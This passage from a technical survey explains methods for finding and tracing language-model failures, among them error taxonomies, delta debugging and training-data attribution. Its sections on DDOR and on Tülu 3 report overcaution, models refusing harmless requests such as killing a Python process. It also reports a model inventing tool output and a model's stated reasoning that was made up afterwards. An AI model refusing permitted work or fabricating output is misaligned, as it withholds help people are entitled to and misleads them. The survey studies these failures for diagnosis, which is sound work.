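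GPT-4o judged the answers that Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, gave to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. It found no issue in 78.4% of them. The most common issues were calculation errors, in 13.2% of all answers, and misunderstanding the problem, in 11.8%. These add up to more than the 21.6% of answers that had any issue, so some answers must have had both. On average, the judge's critiques matched about 2.2 issues per faulty answer. Giving the model a calculator would therefore raise the share of correct answers by less than 13.2 percentage points, because some of the answers with calculation errors would still be wrong for another reason.

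The list also depends on the judge's instructions. On questions about technical support documents, a judge with task-specific criteria reported more unsupported claims, while a judge with general instructions reported that some answers ended abruptly. Each run also produces its own list, which makes it hard to compare two models. On the same support questions, Mixtral's most common issue was "omission of necessary details or steps", at 36.3%, while the most common issue for Phi-4, a newer model, was "lacks completeness and necessary details", at 10.9%. These are probably much the same fault, but Mixtral's list also had a separate issue for incomplete answers, at 31.2%, so the 36.3% and 10.9% figures aren't directly comparable.

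A fixed list of categories avoids this. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) used a method called ErrorMap to build such a list, ErrorAtlas, from the errors of 83 models on 35 datasets. The datasets cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine, programming and the use of software tools. The researchers sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, around 7,000 in total, and processed them as follows.

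1. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, receives the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models.
2. It lists what a correct solution requires and checks the wrong answer against each requirement, quoting the relevant passage.
3. It identifies the first major error, because later mistakes often follow from it, and gives that error a short label.
4. It sorts the labels into categories, revising them with each new batch, and assigns every label to one category. It can repeat this within a category to create subcategories.

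ErrorAtlas has 17 main categories. The table lists the six with the highest percentages and, for comparison, their shares on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, three demanding benchmarks that mostly test reasoning.

| Category | All 35 datasets | Three reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 8% |
| Misinterpreted specification | 11.5% | 6% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | 35% |
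| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | 12% |
| Computation error | 8.5% | 22% |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% | under 1% |

The most common category therefore depends heavily on which datasets are included. Even for the full collection the order is uncertain, because another list in the paper, also sorted by frequency, has logical errors first. On the reasoning benchmarks, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues class about 44% of the errors as more technical than logical, such as miscalculations and missing elements, so a benchmark's purpose is a poor guide to why models fail it.

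The categories are also too broad to be failure modes in Huang and colleagues' sense. For example, two errors with different causes both count as a missing required element. When asked for the positive whole numbers that satisfy *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ = 2001, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite found all three orderings of 10, 10 and 1 but gave only one as its final answer. When asked "what does tasmar contain", about a drug for Parkinson's disease, GPT-4o named the active ingredient and described its use, while the reference also listed 13 inactive ingredients. GPT-4o had interpreted the question differently, and arguably reasonably. A developer would have to look at the subcategories, or the errors themselves, to find something to fix.

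Most of the validation relied on another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 91.1% of the individual diagnoses. It also chose the assigned category over a random one 92% of the time, but this is an easy test because a random category will often be plainly wrong. In a harder check, the researchers reworded the instructions, diagnosed the same errors again, and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. In 45% of the pairs, both labels expressed the same idea, one less fully than the other. Another 30% differed only in how specific they were, and the remaining 25% named different errors. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that one mistake can often be described in several valid ways. Even so, a tester should get a second diagnosis before acting on the first.

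The list as a whole was more stable. The process recovered 88% of the categories with a larger sample and reworded instructions, and 52%, including most of the common ones, with a smaller model and half the original sample. The method also needs answers that show some working, so it can't diagnose a model that replies with only a letter.

Because the categories are fixed, developers can use them to see where one version of a model improves on another. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4.8% higher on average than the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash on a general set of benchmarks. Pro made considerably fewer computation errors and left its reasoning incomplete less often. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that Pro might be worth its price for work that involves calculations but not for ordinary writing. Both models are now long outdated, but a developer could compare two current versions the same way.

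### Where two models differ

All these methods need someone to decide which answers are wrong. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) avoids this by comparing how well two models predict existing text. It records the probability each model gives each word in context, across about 80 million words from websites, books, code and academic papers. If one model gives the next word a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.2, the first predicts that word better.

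For each word, the program joins an embedding of the context and the two probabilities into one list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder then breaks these lists down into 3,000 features. The program keeps a feature only if the two models differ clearly on the words that activate it most, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet describes what those words have in common. The researchers corrected or discarded poor descriptions by hand.

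The resulting patterns are much narrower than ErrorAtlas categories. The larger of two Llama 2 models predicted dialect and old-fashioned spelling better, while the smaller predicted tabs in stories better. The chat version of the smaller model predicted the text much worse overall than the version without chat training but did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them, including the word "were" after "if you".

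Tjuatja and Neubig then tested whether such differences also appear in the text the models write. They chose eight features that had separated Llama 2 from another model, OLMo 2, and predicted which model would produce certain words or symbols more often. Six of the eight predictions held in 500 new texts from each model. One of the other two concerned "morrow", as in the old spelling "to-morrow", but neither model produced the word in those texts. In 5,000 further texts from each model, Llama 2 produced "morrow" 20 times and OLMo 2 never did.

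A difference between two models isn't necessarily a failure, and a weakness that both share won't appear. The method is most useful to a developer who has just changed a model and wants to know what else the change affected.

### Patterns that appear by chance

Chance alone can make a few slices look weak, and a program may examine hundreds of groups. Suppose it sorts 4,000 items into 200 groups of 20, and the model's true error rate is 10% in every group. A group should have two errors on average. The chance that it has six or more is

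P(*E* ≥ 6) = Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 6 to 20,

which is about 1.1%, where *E* is the number of errors in the group and C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of 20. Across 200 groups, about two will reach six errors by luck. Each will appear to have an error rate of at least 30%, three times the average, and a language model will readily find something that its items have in common.

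Testing each group separately for significance doesn't solve this. If iSEA's program tested 500 words unrelated to errors, about 25 would still have p-values below 0.05. The tester could use a stricter threshold, 0.05 divided by the number of groups (the Bonferroni correction). With 200 groups of 20, a group would then need nine errors to count as significant. But a group with a true error rate of 30% would have that many only 11% of the time, so the correction would filter out most of the real weaknesses along with the false ones.

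It works better to test the few most suspicious groups on new items. The tester collects, say, 100 new items that fit each group's description. A group with a true error rate of 10% will produce 20 or more errors in only about one in 500 such samples, while a group with a true rate of 30% will do so in about 99% of them. Self-Challenge similarly checked its patterns on new questions. Writing new items also tests whether the description is specific enough, because a tester can't write 100 matching items if it is too vague.

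SEAL's results show why new items matter. The figure for waterfront businesses comes from only three errors in 11 reviews. The errors that suggested the group also count toward its error rate. If even one of the three was a labelling fault, the accuracy would rise from about 73% to 82%. The evidence for clubs is stronger, with about 57 errors compared with about 29 expected at the overall error rate. That difference is too large to blame on chance, but it doesn't explain why reviews of clubs are harder.

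### Whether the descriptions help people

Users generally like these tools. The ten experts who tried Errudite agreed almost unanimously that it made findings easier to reach. Twelve practitioners and researchers rated CLEAR 4.25 out of 5 for saving time and 3.83 for trustworthiness, though some found the issues it identified vague. One of the three engineers who tried iSEA had trouble interpreting some of its rules, such as those based on prepositions. These opinions don't establish that the patterns were real or that anyone made better decisions because of them.

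A stricter test is whether people who learn a model's failure patterns can tell when to rely on it. In an experiment published in 2023, people learned such patterns and then answered questions with the model's help. The teaching made their answers more accurate with an image-recognition model but not with GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU's exam questions. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

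One possibility was that the model had no patterns worth teaching. To check, they measured two properties of a group of items *G*:

coverage(*G*) = errors in *G* / all the model's errors

error ratio(*G*) = errors in *G* / correct answers in *G*

If a model makes 100 errors and a group of 60 items contains 20 of them, the group's coverage is 20% and its ratio of errors to correct answers (the error ratio) is 20/40, or 0.5. Both need to be fairly high for the group to be a useful warning. A group such as "complex problems" may cover most of the errors but also include many items the model gets right, while a group of only two items, both errors, rarely matters.

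Stringham and colleagues grouped items by the datasets' existing labels and counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model was wrong at least a third of the time. On MathCAMPS, a set of problems labelled by school mathematics skill, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such groups, which contained 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which contained 11.2%. On MMLU's health questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo had two groups, which contained 36.7% of its errors. Both models therefore had groups worth teaching, although the errors of GPT-4o, the stronger model, were much more scattered.

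They then tested whether automatic methods could find these known patterns. Another model scored how well the generated descriptions matched the known labels, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The method from the 2023 experiment, which clusters embeddings and has a language model describe the clusters, never scored above 3.25, and descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important. Giving GPT-4o all the errors and asking what they had in common usually did better, scoring from 2.86 to 4.47 when it was given only the questions. A method that also gave GPT-4o the successes usually did worse than this simpler one.

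Testers still have reason to examine successes despite this last result. The scores measured only whether a method found the known patterns, so a method lost nothing by also listing false ones, which successes would help to rule out. The known patterns were school subjects and mathematical skills, so methods scored well by describing what the questions were about. A method that correctly identified a mechanism found in several subjects could have scored badly.

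Stringham and colleagues also questioned how the earlier experiment had measured success, because someone may learn that a model is bad at a subject and still use it if they can't answer the question themselves. They asked 20 people only whether they would use the model for each of 20 MMLU questions, then taught them the patterns from the 2023 experiment and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large. But everyone was taught the patterns and saw the same questions twice, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Most participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends, recruited after a trial with crowdworkers produced few usable answers.

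People's accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics, but it fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. Where accuracy fell, people seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit. Showing people a few near-miss successes with each description might help them see where a pattern stops. ProbeLLM does this for the language model that writes its descriptions, but Stringham and colleagues didn't test it with people.

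## Finding the part of an input that triggers a failure

The inputs in a group of failures usually share several features, and any of them could be responsible. To find the trigger, a tester takes one failing input, removes or replaces one part of it and asks the model again. Because a model's answers vary, the tester has to run each version many times and compare the failure rates.

Claude Haiku 4.5 makes an error simple enough to examine in this way. When Murray and colleagues asked it "Is 5+8=13?", it replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." The second sentence suggests the model can add, but the model may have just copied the sum from the question.

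### Changing the numbers and the wording

Murray and colleagues first kept the wording fixed and changed the numbers, always asking about a correct sum. Haiku rejected most sums of small numbers *x* and *y*. Most of the exceptions had *x* = *y* or *x* = 2*y*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected many correct sums, in a patchier pattern.

They then fixed the sum at 2+5=7 and tried 60 wordings on Haiku, 20 times each. The table gives some of the results.

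| Wording | Replies of "No" |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Does 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Could 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is 2.0+5=7? | 100% |
| Is 2+5.0=7? | 5% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is two+five=seven? | 0% |

Haiku never answered "No" to 16 of the 60 wordings, so it can identify the sum as correct, but it answered "No" every time to 33 others. A wording with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Small differences in the table could therefore be due to chance, but chance can't explain a difference between 0% and 100%.

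Murray and colleagues saw no clear pattern of syntax or formatting in these results, but the results do rule out some simple explanations. For example, the word "is" can't be the whole trigger, because "Does 2+5=7?" fails even though it lacks the word, and "Is it true that 2+5=7?" succeeds even though it contains it.

As with contrast sets, an edit can change the right answer. One of the 33 wordings was "Is 2+5≠7?", to which "No" is correct.

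### Delta debugging

Trying changes by hand is slow when the input is long. Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this for ordinary software with an algorithm called delta debugging. It splits an input into units, such as words, lines or characters, and searches for a smaller input that still triggers the failure.

1. Split the input into *n* parts of about equal size, starting with two.
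2. Test each part alone. If one still fails, discard the rest, split that part in two and repeat.
3. If no part fails alone, remove each part in turn and test what remains. If a remainder still fails, keep it and continue with *n* − 1 parts, or two if that is larger.
4. If every remainder passes, double *n* and try again with smaller parts.
5. Stop when every part is a single unit and removing any one of them ends the failure.

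In the Haiku results, for example, "Is 2+5=7? Please confirm." fails 95% of the time. It has four units if the sum counts as one. Its first half, "Is 2+5=7?", fails 100% of the time, so the algorithm discards the second half. It then splits the first half into "Is", which contains no sum to deny, and "2+5=7?", which fails 0% of the time. The algorithm therefore stops at "Is 2+5=7?".

Halving isn't enough when a failure depends on units that are far apart. Hildebrandt and Zeller work through an input of eight units that fails only if units 1, 7 and 8 are all present. No half or quarter of the input fails alone. But the input still fails without units 3 and 4, then without 5 and 6 as well, and finally without 2. Finding the three necessary units takes 19 different tests.

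Delta debugging produces a "1-minimal" input, meaning that removing any single unit stops the failure. It may not be the shortest failing input, because removing two units together might still preserve the failure. To be sure of finding the shortest failing version of an 18-word input, a tester might have to try more than 260,000 combinations. Delta debugging needs at most *n*² + 3*n* tests for *n* units, or 378 for 18 words. If one word always causes the failure by itself, about eight tests are enough.

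In Hildebrandt and Zeller's best-known case, the Mozilla web browser crashed after 95 user actions on a page with 896 lines of code. Automatic testing reduced these to three actions and one line in 139 runs.

*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies delta debugging to harmless requests that language models refuse. In the paper's example, a model refuses to answer "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" The algorithm reduces the question to "kill", and the model answers once "terminate" replaces that word. The algorithm removes whole sentences first, and single words only when one sentence is left, so that more of the shortened prompts stay readable. A small judge model decides whether each reply is a refusal, and human experts disagreed with it on 6 of 400 replies. For one set of prompts averaging 18 words, the search took about 18 calls to the target model per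 prompt.

The units can also be larger than sentences. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses delta debugging to cut down the worked examples in prompts.

### Random answers

A compiler or browser with a bug will often crash every time it receives the same input, but a language model may fail on only some attempts. Suppose a model still fails 10% of the time with the trigger removed. If the algorithm tests 18 such versions once each, there is an 85% chance that at least one will fail by chance. The algorithm will then keep that version and lose the real trigger, because it never returns to text it has discarded. The opposite mistake, where a version with the trigger happens to pass, does less harm because the algorithm only keeps text it could have removed.

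Running each version 20 times greatly reduces both risks. If the tester counts a version as failing when at least 8 of its 20 replies are wrong, a version with a true failure rate of 60% will count as failing 98% of the time, and one with a true rate of 10% less than once in 2,000 times. However, the search requires 20 times as many runs.

Zhou and colleagues instead set the temperature to zero, which is cheaper but can hide failures that users see.

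### Parts that interact

Removing parts one at a time can mislead the tester even if the model's answers never vary. "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" fails 100% of the time. Without "correct", it becomes "Is it that 2+5=7?", which fails 0% of the time, so "correct" looks like the trigger. But removing "it" and "that" as well leaves "Is 2+5=7?", which fails 100% of the time. Removing "correct" prevents the failure only if "it" and "that" stay in the prompt.

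Zhou and colleagues found a similar dependence on context. Each of their fragments was enough to cause a refusal by itself, but usually not when another model wrote a new, harmless prompt around it. One target model, Qwen3-30B, refused only 30% of the new prompts that contained one fragment and 38% of those that contained two fragments on related topics.

Their repairs also suggest that many prompts have more than one trigger. When they rewrote only the fragment, an average of 86% of the wrongly refused prompts in the XSTest dataset received an answer. In OR-Bench, whose prompts are about twice as long, the figure was 52%, compared with 64% when they rewrote the whole prompt. Their program finds only one fragment per prompt, which they describe as a minimal sufficient trigger rather than the unique root cause.

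Another approach is to start from one input that fails and one that passes, and look for the smallest difference between them. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) extended delta debugging to do this. For Haiku, "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and "Is it true that 2+5=7?" are such a pair. Both are ordinary questions, so comparing them avoids the common problem that very short inputs may no longer make sense.

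### When the shortest input explains little

Feng and colleagues (2018) studied input reduction, which deletes words from an input for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. They found that models can remain confident on fragments that mean nothing to people. Such a fragment is enough to produce the prediction, but it may be poor evidence of how the model handled the full input.

Zhou and colleagues extracted fragments from prompts that GPT-5 refused. Some are barely readable, such as "some questionable methods taxes?" and "creating a duplicate ethical?". The researchers classify all the fragments as related to safety, which is plausible from the words, but a model may refuse a garbled fragment for a different reason than it refused the original question.

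*SEDCoT* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to translate old COBOL programs. The paper uses a program that crashes on both "abc" and "ab" to illustrate a risk of shortening inputs. Delta debugging reduces "abc" to "ab" because both crash, but if the crashes have different causes, the developer will repair the wrong bug. SEDCoT therefore tries to repair a program with the full input first, and shortens the input only in the last round.

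Hildebrandt and Zeller's algorithm allows three test results: pass, fail and "unresolved". A tester of language models can use "unresolved" for any shortened version of the input that a person couldn't answer, or on which the model makes a different kind of error. For Haiku, a version would count as failing only if the model said a correct sum was wrong and then gave the same sum as its answer. This rule leaves a longer input than a simple pass-or-fail test would, but that input is more likely to preserve the original failure.

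### Wording, context and layout

Users will run into a failure more often if it doesn't depend on one exact wording. Murray and colleagues retested SURF's prompts, using 90,000 replies per search, and found that rewording them lowered the average failure rates only slightly. The exact phrasing therefore can't have been essential to most of these failures.

An average can hide a strong effect of wording. Across 60 versions of the 2+5=7 question, Haiku said "No" 65% of the time on average, but the rate for 49 of them was exactly 0% or 100%. A tester should therefore look at the rate for each version. If all the rates are close to 65%, the trigger is probably something the versions share, such as their subject. If the rates split between 0% and 100%, the trigger is more likely to be in the phrasing.

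The text before a question can also affect whether a model fails. Tülu 3, the open model that denies true facts about inventions, did so less often when Murray and colleagues put other exchanges before the question, even when those exchanges showed an assistant denying similar claims. A trigger found in a single message may not work later in a conversation, so testers should try it there too.

Layout alone can cause many errors. Murray and colleagues took 1,500 logical reasoning questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and added phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:" without changing the problems. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often just one word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Its training data had included the same layout on tasks that called for brief answers. Qwen2-7B showed little change in length or accuracy, so the new layout hadn't made the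 questions harder for every model.

Accuracy probably fell because the reasoning was missing. To check, a tester could keep the layout but ask the model to work through each problem step by step. If accuracy recovered, the layout would matter mainly because it shortens the answers.

### Dividing an effect among several features

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) describes a method for estimating how much each of several features contributes to a failure. A language model compares wrong solutions with correct ones and proposes conditions that might make errors more likely. The method then adds these conditions to problems the target model solved and removes them from problems it got wrong, recalculating the correct answers where necessary. Finally, it uses Shapley values to divide the effect among the conditions.

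Suppose a tester suspects two features of a mathematics problem, an irrelevant number (A) and a change of units (B), and measures these error rates:

| Features present | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| A only | 15% |
| B only | 25% |
| Both | 65% |

Adding A to a plain problem raises the error rate by 10 points, and adding A to a problem that already has B raises it by 40. The Shapley value of A is the average over the two possible orders, (10 + 40)/2 = 25 points. The corresponding increases for B are 20 and 50 points, so its Shapley value is (20 + 50)/2 = 35 points. The two values add up to the 60-point increase from adding both A and B.

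For a set *F* of any number of features, the value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other features, |*S*| is the number of features in it, and *v*(*S*) is the result when exactly those features are present. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

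A Shapley value can hide the interaction a developer most needs to know about. In the example, A's Shapley value is 25 points, but removing A would lower the error rate by 40 points in a problem that also has B and by only 10 in a problem without B. The four original rates are therefore more useful than the two Shapley values. With more features, there are too many rates to read, and soon too many to measure. Five features have 32 combinations and 20 have more than a million, so Yang uses only five.

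In Yang's results, the highest value for a group of basic algebra problems was 0.37, for area calculation. For programs with loops and recursion, it was 0.27, for updating a variable unconditionally. Some of the other failure modes, such as "logical consistency errors", describe a mistake in the answer rather than a feature of the question, so it is hard to see how anyone could add one to a problem without changing much else.

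The rankings were also unstable. Yang repeated the analysis on random samples of each group and compared the orders with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Even with 40 problems per sample, the average τ was between 0.33 and 0.44 for all six groups, which means only about 70% of the pairs of failure modes were in the same order in both samples. Which failure modes made the list varied less between samples, so such a list can give a developer ideas, but its order isn't a reliable guide to what to fix first.

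### Triggers, mechanisms and the model's own explanation

A trigger is a feature of the input, and a mechanism is the process inside the model that turns that input into an error. Hildebrandt and Zeller shortened a compiler-crashing program from 755 characters to 77 and identified two compiler settings that prevented the crash. They still couldn't say where in the compiler's code the fault was.

The same is true of Haiku. It may tend to answer "No" to certain forms of question before it has processed the sum, or it may process the sum correctly and then fail to use the result. Both explanations fit the table of wordings. A tester could ask Haiku to work out the sum before saying yes or no, which would help if the first explanation is right. But tests of prompts alone are unlikely to show which explanation is correct.

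*Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models* (Beekman, 2026) distinguishes symptoms, which anyone can observe in a model's output, from signs, which usually require special instruments or expertise to detect. Signs can also mislead. For example, attention weights measure how strongly a model links one word to another, but Beekman cautions that a high weight doesn't necessarily mean the word caused the output.

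Changing the model's internal activity gives stronger evidence. Zhou and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers suppressed internal features that were active during refusals. The model then refused fewer harmless requests but also began to answer unsafe ones. The features evidently contributed to refusals in general, so they don't explain why the model mistook particular harmless requests for dangerous ones.

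A model's own explanation may not reveal why it failed. Yang notes that earlier studies often found a model's stated reasoning to be a justification made up afterwards. In a related test, Yang had GPT-4o-mini solve problems, then gave the same model only the steps of each solution, without the question. When the original answer was correct, the steps led to the right answer 98% of the time for school mathematics problems, but only 39% of the time for questions that combine facts from several documents. This may be partly because the steps for the multi-document questions left out needed facts. Even for the mathematics problems, where the steps were almost always enough to produce the answer, the model may still have reached its original answer in another way.

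A model's explanation of its own error is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test. If Haiku's explanation for its mistake about 5+8=13 were that it misread the 13, a tester could check whether the error disappears in questions without a 13. Murray and colleagues' results already include that check, because Haiku also answered that 2+5=7 is false.

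## Tracing a failure to the training data

A user who knows what triggers a failure can avoid it, but a developer who wants to remove the failure also needs to know where the model learned it. Searching the training data can take a lot of time and computation. A less demanding test shows whether the data are likely to be at fault.

### A test before any tracing

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, started with models that did badly on a challenge dataset. They fine-tuned each one, meaning that they continued its training, on a few items from that dataset. Then they tested it on the remaining challenge items and on the original test. They describe three outcomes:

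- If the model now does well on both tests, the original training data probably lacked examples of this kind.
- If neither score changes much, the weakness probably lies in the model, which couldn't learn the task even after seeing some examples.
- If the score on the original test falls, the two datasets conflict in some way. For example, one may contain a clue to the answers that doesn't work in the other.

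All three outcomes occurred with ESIM, a natural language inference model from 2017. One challenge dataset added the words "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis, which lowered ESIM's accuracy. Fine-tuning on 100 of these items, a set less than 0.03% the size of its original training data, recovered over 90% of the lost accuracy without reducing accuracy elsewhere. Fine-tuning barely helped with misspellings, even for a version of ESIM that read individual letters.

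Training on 100 examples closed the whole gap on items about quantities, but ESIM's score on the original data fell substantially. The model is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and that 95% of those were labeled neutral. Three simple rules were enough to score over 80%.

These models are long obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest. The test is still usable, but a closed gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because ESIM may have learned only to ignore "and true is true", which would not help with any other misleading repetition.

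### Accidental patterns in post-training data

If the training data seem to be the cause, the developer has to find which part. Murray and colleagues attribute many strange failures to accidental patterns in post-training data, such as a link between formal wording and code. Developers can easily miss these patterns because each block of examples has its own purpose and often nobody checks the combined dataset. The examples also teach the model to write code sometimes, without showing it the limits of that behaviour.

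Their program TURF looks for such patterns, starting from a single failure, such as one that SURF has found.

1. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training response. The program sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters by meaning, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as one feature.
2. A judge describes the failing response in ten phrases without knowing what is wrong with it. Another judge, who has the rubric, picks the three phrases most responsible for the violation.
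3. For each of these phrases, the program finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data.
4. It looks up the prompts that led to those responses and counts how often each prompt cluster occurs.
5. It describes the failing prompt in ten phrases and matches each to a cluster. The phrase whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

The first judge is not given the rubric because a judge that had it tended to write phrases like "didn't follow instructions", which don't help find similar responses.

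TURF produces a statement of the form "when the model sees this trigger, it does this, which causes this violation". In one case, a user asked for an explanation of mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer and without code, and the model gave a long answer with code. Among the 1,000 closest matches in the training data, 847 prompts mentioned a programming concept, 312 mentioned Python and 3 were in Korean, so TURF would name the programming concept as the trigger.

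TURF doesn't correct these counts for how common a feature is, so a common feature can get a high count whatever the failure. If 80% of all training prompts were in English, "the query is in English" would get about 800 hits for almost any failure. A low count can also be strong evidence if the feature is rare. When Tülu 3 said that its own developer, Ai2, had made other companies' models, the suspected trigger got only 212 hits. But only 220 of the dataset's roughly 940,000 prompts concern the model's identity, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none.

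The table lists some of the patterns that Murray and colleagues found in Tülu 3's data, using TURF or a simple keyword search.

| What Tülu 3 does | Pattern in its training data | Size of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless questions about the iPhone 13 | Refusals to give technical details of the phone | Several examples |
| Says that Ai2 made other companies' models | Questions about who made Tülu 3 | 220 examples |
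| Denies true claims about inventions | Denials of false claims in the same form | About 250 examples |
| Answers formally worded prompts with code | "Elucidate" and similar words, mostly in coding exercises | About 2,000 uses of "elucidate", 85% from one dataset |
| Ends solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct" | The same phrase after 93% of such problems | Over 100,000 examples |

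Some of the training data were bad. In one example, a parent asks how to interest a child in reading, and the assistant replies with a short story called "Alex's Literary Adventure". Tülu 3 learned to answer some simple questions with fiction, and did so about 8% of the time on the prompts that Murray and colleagues show.

These patterns can also lower benchmark scores. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. In the same dataset, 65% of the responses use the Python module sympy. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes invents the module's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics problems without changing their content, the model used sympy 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

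### Changing the data and training again

TURF finds examples associated with a failure, but this doesn't prove that they caused it. Murray and colleagues checked two of the patterns by changing the data and training new models.

To trace the phrase "I hope it is correct", researchers varied how many two-part training problems contained it and how many had it removed. Models that never saw the phrase during this stage never used it, so it didn't come from earlier training. Adding problems without the phrase made models use it less often.

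The other check concerned inventions. Tülu 3's training data include prompts like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", paired with a response that he didn't. The trained model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues reduced these wrong denials either by removing the training examples that rejected false claims or by adding examples that accepted true ones. In every version, the model still rejected over 90% of false claims, so it kept the behaviour that the developers wanted.

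The denials came from a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that trains the model to push back against users. Leaving out the whole dataset also made the model less likely to deny true claims. Most of those prompts have nothing to do with inventions, so examples that look unlike a failure can still contribute to it.

These experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Tülu 3 then goes through reinforcement learning and related training. Murray and colleagues compared its published versions and found that the later stages strengthened some accidental patterns and weakened others, but generally didn't remove them. The patterns also appeared in all three model sizes, up to 405 billion parameters.

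### Estimating the influence of one example

TURF looks for a shared feature. Influence functions score individual training examples by estimating how the model's output would change if an example had been absent. Retraining without each example in turn would answer this directly, but a dataset of a million examples would need a million training runs. In 2017, Koh and Liang adapted an older statistical method to estimate the answer from the finished model:

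*I*(*z*, *z*′) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is a training example, *z*′ is the output to explain, and *L* is the loss, which is low when the model gives a text a high probability. The gradient ∇*L* lists how the loss would change with a small increase in each of the model's parameters. The Hessian *H* describes how the average training loss curves around the finished model, which affects how far the parameters would move if *z* were removed. Dividing *I* by the number of training examples gives the predicted rise in the loss on *z*′ from removing *z*. If *z*′ is a wrong answer, a large positive *I* means *z* made that answer more likely.

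Suppose a model always predicts the same number θ, and its loss on a value *z* is (θ − *z*)²/2. It trains on ten numbers with an average of 5, so θ is 5. One of the ten is 14. For a test value of 3, the gradient of the loss is 5 − 3 = 2, and for the 14 it is 5 − 14 = −9. *H* is 1, so *I* is −18, and the formula predicts that removing the 14 would lower the loss on 3 by 1.8. Retraining on the other nine numbers gives a θ of 4, and the loss actually falls by 1.5.

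The formula is much harder to use on a language model. *H* has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters has an *H* with 49 billion billion entries. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) points out that each gradient is also as large as the model. According to *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026), the exact calculation can take more computation than retraining the model. Practical methods therefore approximate *H* or leave it out.

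The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, with the loss curving upward in every direction. Large networks rarely meet this condition. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats the scores as a measure of how the model responds when an example gets more weight, not as a direct prediction of what would happen if the model were retrained without it. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) also reports that, because of randomness in training, the same example may look critical in one run and irrelevant in the next.

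Researchers often check such methods with the linear datamodeling score. They retrain the model on many subsets of the data and correlate the results with the method's predictions. This takes a lot of compute, although Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, matched the usual accuracy with two to five times fewer retrainings. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports scores for MAGIC, a related method that follows an example's effect through each training step. The correlation was only 0.17 to 0.22 over a full training run of a small model, but 0.86 to 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps in a somewhat larger one. Results from a short fine-tuning run may therefore be a poor guide to how well a method works over a full training run.

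In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the highest-scoring examples are the relevant ones. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact. For the test items that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained that construction or fact.

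The best influence methods scored 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", 30% for reflexives such as "himself", and 35% for facts. A word-matching search found the reflexives 100% of the time but did worse than the best influence method on facts. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. A developer who reads the top ten sentences should expect to find related material more often than the source of an error.

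### Comparing internal activity

Two newer methods compare the model's internal activity on different texts instead of working with all its parameters.

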